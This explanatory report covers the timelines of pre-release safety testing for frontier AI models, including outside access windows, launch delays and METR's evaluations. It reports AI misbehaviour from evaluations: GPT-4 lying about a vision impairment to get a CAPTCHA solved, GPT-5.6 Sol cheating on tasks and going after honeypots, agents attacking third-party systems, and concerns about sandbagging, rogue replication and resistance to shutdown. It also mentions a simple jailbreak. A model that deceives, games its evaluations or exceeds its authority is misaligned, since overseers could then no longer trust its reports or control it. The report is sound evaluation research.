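# How long safety testing of AI models takes before release, and what the delays cost

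## What is tested before release, and which clocks run

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards before release. The developer's staff do most of the testing. Outside organisations and government institutes do the rest, usually under confidentiality agreements and short deadlines. The practice mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a new one may be able to do something harmful that no earlier model could.

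Three questions come up whenever a company launches or postpones such a model: how long the testing takes, how much revenue and how much of its lead over rivals the company loses by waiting, and whether giving outsiders confidential access makes the model easier to steal. People often muddle the first question because a single launch involves several periods of quite different lengths, and most of them are called "testing".

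### From training to launch

Training a language model begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, and testers can start work on one long before training ends.

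Developers also make a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. Testers want it because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to, and someone who gets past the refusals could get the explanation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, the company tested several snapshots during training. It decided the risk level at the end, based on the release candidate's abilities and the trend leading up to it.

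A company's own staff normally get a new model before anyone else, and companies have recently begun testing models before this internal deployment. When early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before opening an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. This was Anthropic's first such review, and it was done out of concern that the model might damage the company's own systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models became widely available to staff as coding agents only after "blocking" alignment evaluations and then a period of restricted use.

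Outside testers tend to get access to a model late. They normally work through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without refusals. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer.

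Developers test a model, fix problems and test again before they decide on release, according to Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). When time is short, the last round of testing may not happen. OpenAI repaired a weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the model's launch in April 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had only OpenAI's own assurance that its red-teaming, the deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, had confirmed the repair.

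The decision is a matter of judgment. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the company's assessment of risk. The company publishes a system card, a report on the model and its tests, with each release. Testing continues after release. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after Astra's launch, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a victim through software or suppliers it relies on.

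### What the tests look for, and who runs them

AI companies agree fairly well on what to look for. Among the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most common concerns are help with biological weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections, and nine give conditions for stopping a release if the protections are not ready. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accordingly describes two stages in which developers assess what the model can do, then whether the protections are good enough.

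Some of the biology tests need people. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had outside experts work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate how much it added on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Other biology tests need only computers. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

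In hacking tests, the model has to find flaws in real software and write code that exploits them. These tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. A count of testing days leaves out the work of building replacement tests like this one.

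METR specialises in testing autonomy. Its main measure is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, given as the hours a skilled human would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so its result depended on how METR scored the cheating. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. Testers therefore still have work to do after the last task has run, because they must decide which successes were real.

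Tests for misalignment check whether a model deceives, cheats or oversteps its instructions, including when no user has asked for harm. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, studies this kind of scheming. OpenAI made its own version of these tests, which places honeypots (tempting targets) next to a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the honeypots in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

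Safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to block dangerous answers, can be tested late. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. Before release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology abilities, ran its knowledge tests and agent tasks with OpenAI's filters switched off, and had its own scientists probe the model. It tested the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

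Government testers concentrate on similar dangers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given early access to its o3 model to the US institute that is now CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, for tests of cyber and biological abilities. UK AISI tested cyber and chemical abilities, among others. Private testers' contracts can limit their independence. Those excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and submit publications for approval. SecureBio's policy is to disclose what access it had and say if it was too little, but no general rule requires this of every tester. Many published testing durations come from developers.

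### The clocks

An access window is the period when an outside tester can use a model before release, and testing time is the part of that window spent testing. A window's length also depends on whether it is counted in business days or calendar days. SecureBio agreed on five business days with Astra and got four, which its disclosure also gives as six calendar days, NPR reports. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post that collects published windows, miclchen warns that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation. Notice is separate from both access and testing time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

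Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the usual yardstick, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

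A government review is the time officials have with a model before release, such as the 30-day review in the United States, and they may spend only part of it on tests. A hold is a period in which a finished model stays out of general release, whether or not anybody is testing it. For example, Anthropic ran its full set of assessments on Mythos Preview and then offered it only to selected partners, for cyber defence. A waiting period is a fixed minimum time before release or before some stated use, and it continues even if the tests finish early.

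Pausing training delays models that do not exist yet. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a hacking evaluation compromised a third party's systems, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer, and restarted the large run on 28 August. Those runs were for future versions of Astra, and the first Astra went on sale six days after the restart. OpenAI had also delayed parts of that release while it built and tested safeguards, but that delay was separate from the training pause.

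A hypothetical launch shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose a company starts testing an early checkpoint on Monday 2 February, while post-training continues. An outside tester has access to a near-final checkpoint from Monday 6 April to Friday 17 April. The tester spends three of those ten working days connecting its software, five running tests and two writing up the results. Training ends on 10 April. On 20 April the company's red-teamers break the safeguards, and engineers spend that week repairing them and the next week retesting. The servers, prices and apps are ready for a launch on Monday 27 April, but the model comes out on Monday 4 May.

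| What someone counts | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tester's testing time | 9 to 15 April | 5 working days |
| Outside access window | 6 to 17 April | 10 working days, 12 calendar days |
| First outside access to launch | 6 April to 4 May | 4 weeks |
| End of training to launch | 10 April to 4 May | 24 days |
| First in-house test to launch | 2 February to 4 May | 13 weeks |
| Delay that testing and repair caused | 27 April to 4 May | 1 week |

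Outsiders tested this model for one week, while testing as a whole took three months, so a critic and the company could cite different figures and both be right. Neither figure measures the delay, which also happened to be one week.

### When testing delays a launch

The tests of February and March ran while the model was still in training, and the outside tester finished while engineers were still preparing the servers, so cancelling all of that work would not have made the launch any earlier. The retest delayed the launch by a week because by then everything else was waiting for it. Project planners use the term "critical path" for the chain of steps that sets the launch date, in which each step must wait for the one before. Work done in parallel with that chain delays the launch only if it runs so long that the other steps have to wait for it.

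Similarly, if a new rule made the company wait 30 days between the end of training and release, the earliest release date would be Sunday 10 May. A Monday launch would slip from 4 May to 11 May, a delay of seven days. The delay would be longer for a company that could otherwise have launched a week after training ended.

Developers can keep tests from delaying a release by starting them on earlier checkpoints. Most participants in Anthropic's human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1 used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative. The drawback is that the tested model differs from the one released. Charnock and colleagues raise the same problem with long access windows, because over 20 business days a model may change so much that the testers' version is too different from the released one. They also expect long windows to take up more of the developer's staff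 time, and say these windows may delay releases. Testing after launch avoids the delay, but the results come when people already have the model, as SecureBio's 66% finding did.

Checks of the final safeguards and tests before internal use are harder to reschedule. The safeguard checks can't start until the safeguards are finished. A 24-hour review before internal use delays staff access to the model by a day, but it delays the public launch only if staff can't make up that day later.

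Faster testing shortens only the part of a delay that is spent on testing. OpenAI, for example, spent part of the weeks before Astra's release building protections. Even an instant test would have changed little for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept the model from general release because of the hacking ability that its tests had already found.

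## Claude and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: months of testing before launch

By the end of the summer of 2022, Anthropic had the first Claude and OpenAI had GPT-4, both powerful new chat models. Neither company released its model until March 2023. Both companies tested their models during those months but also did other work, so the time before release doesn't show how long testing took.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

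Anthropic had launched the year before and had roughly 50 staff when it finished training Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew that a release could bring the company money and fame, according to a 2024 TIME profile, but he chose to continue internal safety testing. About three months later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a boom in AI investment.

Accounts of the delay differ on its length. Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the month Claude launched, dates the training of the first version to spring 2022, nine months to a year before the public could use it. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. TIME's figure of three months runs only to ChatGPT's release on 30 November, which puts its start at the end of August.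 Six months before Claude's launch is September, so the two figures probably start from the same decision. The essay's longer period also includes the spring and summer, when Anthropic had a first version but perhaps not yet the chatbot it considered releasing.

Amodei has said that Anthropic waited because the technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was, and because he did not want Anthropic to start a race. Testing could help with the first concern, but no test result would have made a race less likely. In its essay, Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research ahead of public release, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. NDTV reported that Amodei gave a similar account on a podcast in February 2026, saying that Anthropic felt free to release its model after someone else released one and the arms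 race began. Both accounts attribute the end of the hold to rivals' progress, and neither mentions a test that Claude first had to pass.

### Whether the hold slowed the race

Amodei thinks delaying Claude's release probably gained the world a few months. If Claude had come out in September 2022 and caused the same frenzy as ChatGPT, the race would have started about three months earlier.

But rivals can react to a model they have only heard about. In a forum thread on Anthropic's essay, one commenter guessed from talk of a leak, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demo of Claude. Another commenter replied that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision, and that a model known only to competitors speeds up the field less than one launched with public hype.

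Later reporting supports part of the conjecture. In a Reuters story that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026, four people familiar with the matter said rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI already had people working on a "super-assistant" and, separately, on a chat interface. It had considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

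If this is right, the rumours may have brought ChatGPT's launch forward by more than three months. The hold on Claude delayed the race by about three months, compared with a September launch. If the hold had stayed secret, it might have delayed the race by about six months, until March 2023. The sources are anonymous, though, and OpenAI might have changed its March plan for other reasons.

### Did waiting cost Anthropic billions?

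TIME wrote that the decision to delay Claude "likely" cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but gave no calculation. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay had real commercial consequences. In 2026 he called it very expensive and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He is in a good position to know, but the story also helps his company, since many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money.

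Anthropic lost billions by delaying Claude only if the product would have caught on as ChatGPT did, with about 50 people to build it and keep it running, and if OpenAI would have been slow to respond. A slow response seems doubtful, since OpenAI shipped ChatGPT within two weeks of hearing a rumour. Even a successful early launch might have given Anthropic only a few weeks alone in the market.

The loss also depends on whether customers arrive late or never arrive. Suppose a hypothetical company that launches on time would sell $10 million in its first half-year, $30 million in its second and $90 million in its third, for a total of $130 million after 18 months. If it launches six months late and its sales then follow the same path, it will have sold only $40 million by that point. The $90 million difference equals the latest half-year of sales on the original path, so a fast-growing company's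 loss keeps rising long after the launch. The loss is larger still if a rival has permanently taken some of the customers. Anthropic had earlier Claude models on sale when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but in 2022 it had none to bring in money while it waited.

Anthropic's later growth shows that the delay did not shut it out of the market. According to the report in Daily Sabah, it needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI, then pulled ahead in late 2025 after a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code. In June 2026 it filed to go public a week before OpenAI. The consumer market also remained open to it. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reports that the Claude app reached first place in Apple's App Store in 16 countries during Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

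The delay may still have been expensive. Anthropic spent three years catching up, and nobody knows how large it would be if it had launched first. Its recovery also depended heavily on business customers and programmers, whereas Amodei's claim is about consumers. Fortune described Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world but noted that Claude was still less well known than ChatGPT. Revenue is also hard to compare, because Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the part that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what is left after paying Microsoft. Anthropic very probably gave up a chance at an early lead with consumers, but the figure of "billions" is a guess.

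### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. It released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and "iteration", and it had started testing earlier checkpoints before that. It kept changing the model throughout, so for most of the seven months it had no finished version to release. Its staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

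More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4, each spending 10 to 40 hours over several months, Murgia reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) for the *Financial Times*. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about a year of full-time work for one person. Most of the testers Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 earned that rate, they cost OpenAI between $50,000 and $200,000, which is very little for a project of this size.

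OpenAI did not publish how long each tester had access, as miclchen notes. Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video-editing startup Waymark, was among those who got it early. He recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that OpenAI emailed him access in August 2022. Waymark was about to appear on OpenAI's website as an early adopter, so people with a commercial interest in the model were trying it while OpenAI was still recruiting testers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 outside testers by name, including Labenz, and adds that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's release plans.

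### What the testers found, and what OpenAI changed

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. He also used it to find a place to make the compound, with plug-ins that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that its answers contained more made-up names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations asked about cyberattacks on military systems and got more detailed instructions than she had expected. Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer over the test period.

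The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, studied whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and earn the money to keep running. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes describes how her team gave the model a task and some tools, watched where it failed, then added a tool or corrected the mistake and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, for instance, so a person carried out its browsing commands. Evaluators call this work elicitation. It is meant to reveal what a model could do with better equipment, and it takes up most of their time. In one trial, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

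ARC found that the versions it tested could not replicate on their own. Seven months was plenty of time for such a test, but ARC lacked the access to do it properly. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question). OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both the released version and fine-tuning. The arrangement was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody formally expected it to influence the decision to launch.

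OpenAI used the experts' findings to build automatic tests and to retrain the model. For part of the retraining, staff wrote rubrics for judging answers. A version of GPT-4 then read each prompt and answer and used the rubrics to classify the answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one or disallowed content. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since a model rewarded only for refusals might refuse everything. Some of the prompts came from the red-teamers.

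The released GPT-4 gave disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind ChatGPT. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Other differences between the two models may explain part of the improvement, so we can't tell from these figures how much the months of testing achieved. The safeguards were easy to get around. Aviv Ovadya, one of the GPT-4 testers, later got ChatGPT to write scam emails on the first try by asking for them "for educational purposes", according to Futurism's *How About a Break?*. He concluded that red-teaming alone was not enough.

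Like Anthropic, OpenAI was concerned about racing, and it gave that danger as one reason for its six months of preparation. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans might affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow development. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra wait.

### GPT-4o: more testers, less time

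OpenAI's GPT-4o, which works with speech and images as well as text, had about twice as many outside testers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked from early March to late June 2024 in four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. The first group tested early checkpoints and could only exchange single messages with the model, while the last group tested final candidates in the iPhone app.

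The launch came during this period, on 13 May. miclchen infers from the dates that about two and a half months of the red-teaming took place before the launch and about six weeks after it. Much of the work concerned speech, and OpenAI first offered the advanced voice mode only in a limited trial, so some of the later testing could still affect what most users received.

The tests for catastrophic risks had a much tighter schedule. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before those tests had begun, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* story that the Sun Journal reprinted. The company fit the tests into a single week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, and a member of the preparedness team, which runs them, conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. A 2025 report, which Windows Central repeated, said that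 OpenAI's testing had shrunk further and contrasted it with the "up to six months" that testers had for GPT-4. Each of those testers worked 10 to 40 hours during that period.

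## GPT-5, 2025: where three weeks of outside testing go

OpenAI never published how long each GPT-4 tester had the model, but the main dates for GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, are public. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. miclchen, who collected these dates, did not find a longer access window for any recent model.

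METR describes the evaluation as three weeks of work. There were 17 working days from the first checkpoint to the preliminary results, counting both ends. The whole period before release was 20 working days, which the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. However, the last three may not have been testing days, because it is unclear whether METR could still use the model after 1 August.

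### What METR measured

METR wanted to know whether GPT-5, or a model soon after it, could bring about a catastrophic loss of human control. It concentrated on two routes. In one, AI speeds up AI research so much that AI abilities grow explosively. In the other, called rogue replication, a model gets the money and computers it needs to run on its own and stops people from shutting it down. METR also considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI.

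METR's main measurement was, as usual, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 26 minutes at 80%.

These figures describe how hard a task the model can manage, not its speed, which is usually several times a person's. Its results also varied widely among tasks near the two-hour horizon. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

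METR also set GPT-5 two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours each: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game built to a specification. GPT-5 failed every attempt at both.

METR had access to some of GPT-5's reasoning as well as its answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer found many cases of cheating in this reasoning. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist" about what an outsider can't observe. For example, if a company has trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, clean reasoning is weak evidence that the model is honest.

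METR concluded that neither danger was likely without a dramatic break in the trend. It extended this conclusion to later models, provided they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3 and had no risky design changes. The July 2025 work could therefore save time later, because METR could begin its next evaluation by checking whether the new model was still on the trend.

### Two weeks with the next model, day by day

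METR published a dated log of the next evaluation, which tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. On Tuesday 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint. On Wednesday it got a second connection that showed the model's reasoning, and it sent OpenAI the assurance checklist. A newer checkpoint arrived on Friday.

OpenAI answered the most critical parts of the checklist on Monday 10 November. On Tuesday it told METR that Friday's checkpoint was the final one, but on Wednesday it said that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on Friday 14 November and published its report on 19 November. METR obtained the results in the published report after the warning, except where the report clearly refers to the early checkpoint.

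METR was eight days into a two-week evaluation before it could be confident that it was collecting usable final results. It could still use those days to set up its software and learn how the model behaved, but the evaluation included much less than two weeks of measurements on the released model.

Another limitation of the connection that showed the reasoning was that OpenAI kept the data passing through it. METR requires a guarantee that nobody will store its private tasks, because a model later trained on them could pass by remembering the answers. This may be why METR examined visible reasoning from only 81 runs, none from its largest set of software tasks. It hoped to cover all of its main runs in future.

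METR's measurement used 170 tasks, including 90 from its largest set, a few open-ended AI research problems, and many very short tasks. The 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 40 minutes, a little above GPT-5's, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR also projected how far OpenAI might get within six months. Its upper bound was 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either kind of catastrophe.

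METR wanted to compare different software set-ups for the model but could not run them all on the same tasks. More days with the model would have helped METR do this and read more of the model's reasoning. METR also had very few tasks longer than 20 hours, and it would have had to start building more of them well before the model arrived.

GPT-5's three weeks were at the upper end of what METR has had.

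| Model | Released | METR's time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 days | First access to end of evaluation |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days | First access to end of evaluation |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 3 weeks | Evaluation work |
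| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks | Evaluation work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks | Evaluation work |

OpenAI's system card for o3 gives 15 days, while METR gives three weeks. These are probably the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

Outside testers have not gained time since then. The longest window that miclchen lists for a 2026 model is eight days, which SecureBio had with GPT-5.5 in April. Government institutes and Apollo Research have had a week or less with some Claude models. The published figures for late 2026 range from SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra to the 10 to 14 days' notice that Kasten of Palisade Research describes as common. That notice is at best an upper limit on testing time. METR listed the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not say how many days it had.

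### How long each kind of test takes

Automated question sets are the quickest tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers can compare a new model with earlier ones within days, using mostly automated benchmarks. This is often enough if the model is only slightly better than one they have already tested. A model may answer the questions in only hours, because software can send many at once. SecureBio (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with four question sets, one of which had 322 questions about practical virology. It put each of these questions to models at least ten times. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test.

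People do the slow work on a question set earlier, when they write the questions and measure how well experts answer them. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates take one of its tests on laboratory protocols and 12 take another. A company can reuse such a test until models get too good at it. By September 2026, OpenAI was considering retiring two of its four tests of whether a model could help novices with biological weapons. It was also replacing two tests of biological design with three new ones built on unpublished laboratory data. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide which scores should cause concern.

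Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, take longer. Measuring a model on them usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results. It then tries a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next it starts six runs of every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these finish in about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart. Afterwards, people check the successful runs for cheating.

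A single attempt can also take many hours. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, with experts watching for safety but giving no hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Running more copies doesn't avoid this wait if each step depends on what the model learned in the one before. In a different test, where models improve a small language model, OpenAI saved time by cutting the limit from ten hours to five, but testers don't see what the model would have done with the other five hours.

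To interpret the results, METR needs to know how long people take to do the same tasks. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It can reuse these times for later models, so this work usually happens outside the testing window. But the tasks have become too easy for models, and METR now considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

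Replacing the tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful human attempts at every one. That would take 3,600 hours, or six weeks for 15 people working full time, not counting failed attempts or the time to write the tasks. If METR began only when a new model arrived, the model would probably be on sale before the human baselines were ready.

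Elicitation has no obvious end point, because testers can always try another prompt, tool or scaffold. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and about 2 hours and 40 minutes with METR's. The task sets differed somewhat, but the gap is larger than the difference between GPT-5 and its successor. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers put in as much effort as a realistic attacker would. This is sensible, but testers have to guess how much that is, and new tricks often appear soon after a release.

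Expert red-teaming depends on how many experts are available and when they stop. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in total talking with GPT-5.5, during the same eight days as the automated tests. They found that harmless-sounding framings could weaken some refusals, but they did not test systematically for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), so they could not say whether a determined user would succeed. For GPT-5, a Microsoft team of more than 70 experts tested several checkpoints over several weeks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so this was not an independent test. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in that model's safeguards and repairing them. More experts can do more testing in a week, but they cannot test a repaired safeguard until the repair is finished.

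### Trials with people

The slowest tests are controlled trials, in which one group of people works with a model and another works without it. In biology, novices might try to carry out harmless laboratory procedures that resemble steps towards a weapon. The difference between the groups shows how much the model helps. Researchers have to recruit and screen participants, find laboratory space, and wait for the experiments to finish, which plausibly takes weeks or months. The Frontier Model Forum gives no duration, but it calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that companies can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models.

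Quicker tests can't fully replace trials with people. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let experienced programmers use AI tools on some of their tasks and not on others. The programmers believed the tools made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools, even though models could already do many hour-long programming tasks in METR's tests. When METR gave an AI agent a few tasks from the trial, the agent's code often passed the automatic checks but very rarely passed a human review. Similarly, high scores on biology questions could overstate how much a model helps novices. They could also understate it, if the model is good at explaining things to beginners and the questions don't test that.

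OpenAI launched GPT-5 without having to settle whether the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could, but applied the safeguards for that level of risk anyway. Thirteen months later, OpenAI did the same with Astra, noting that further laboratory trials might change its assessment. A company can save months this way if the safeguards are ready and work well. However, the model refuses some users' legitimate questions, and the approach is less useful for a danger that no available safeguard can contain.

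For models near a dangerous threshold, the Frontier Model Forum estimates that testing specific abilities takes a few days to a couple of weeks once testers have the candidate. Surprising results, wider consultation or a full simulation of an attack add to that. OpenAI's first tests of Astra fit the estimate, but the later work took much longer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that a few days of internal tests had not ruled out critical hacking ability. OpenAI took until 1 September to gather more evidence and conclude that Astra had reached the threshold. It was also building safeguards during those three and a half weeks, so the tests alone may have taken less time.

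### What holds testers up

Testers spend some of their time waiting for computing power. They use a model through an API, which normally limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a customer can process per minute. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. If all 385 of the model's longer runs had used the full allowance, they would have needed 12.3 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 5 million tokens a minute, that would take 41 hours. At 1 million, it would take eight and a half days, longer than METR had with GPT-4.5.

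In practice the runs used less, and METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. The developer can also shorten this wait by raising the limit, but that takes computing power it could use for customers or research. METR doesn't pay for all the computing it uses. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

New checkpoints lengthen testing because testers may have to start again. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and several of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reported its main results for the one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version. Automated tests can be rerun overnight, but people must repeat the 22 hours of expert conversation to find out whether a new version behaves differently. Some developers are trying to test one checkpoint thoroughly and then use automatic measurements to confirm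 that later ones haven't changed much. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider this reliable.

AI now does much of the transcript reading that only people used to do. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search the 385 longer runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, so METR's staff read those instead of all 385, and they confirmed cheating in 14. The monitor had caught 95% of the known cases in an earlier collection, so it probably missed few cases here. Counting the 14 runs as successes would have raised the model's time horizon from about 2 hours and 45 minutes to 3 hours and 48 minutes.

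People still had to decide what counted as cheating, and for GPT-5.6 Sol none of the options gave a usable estimate. METR got estimates of about 11 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then had no data. To narrow that range, METR would have needed new runs in which the model didn't cheat, or tasks that were harder to cheat on, rather than more reading.

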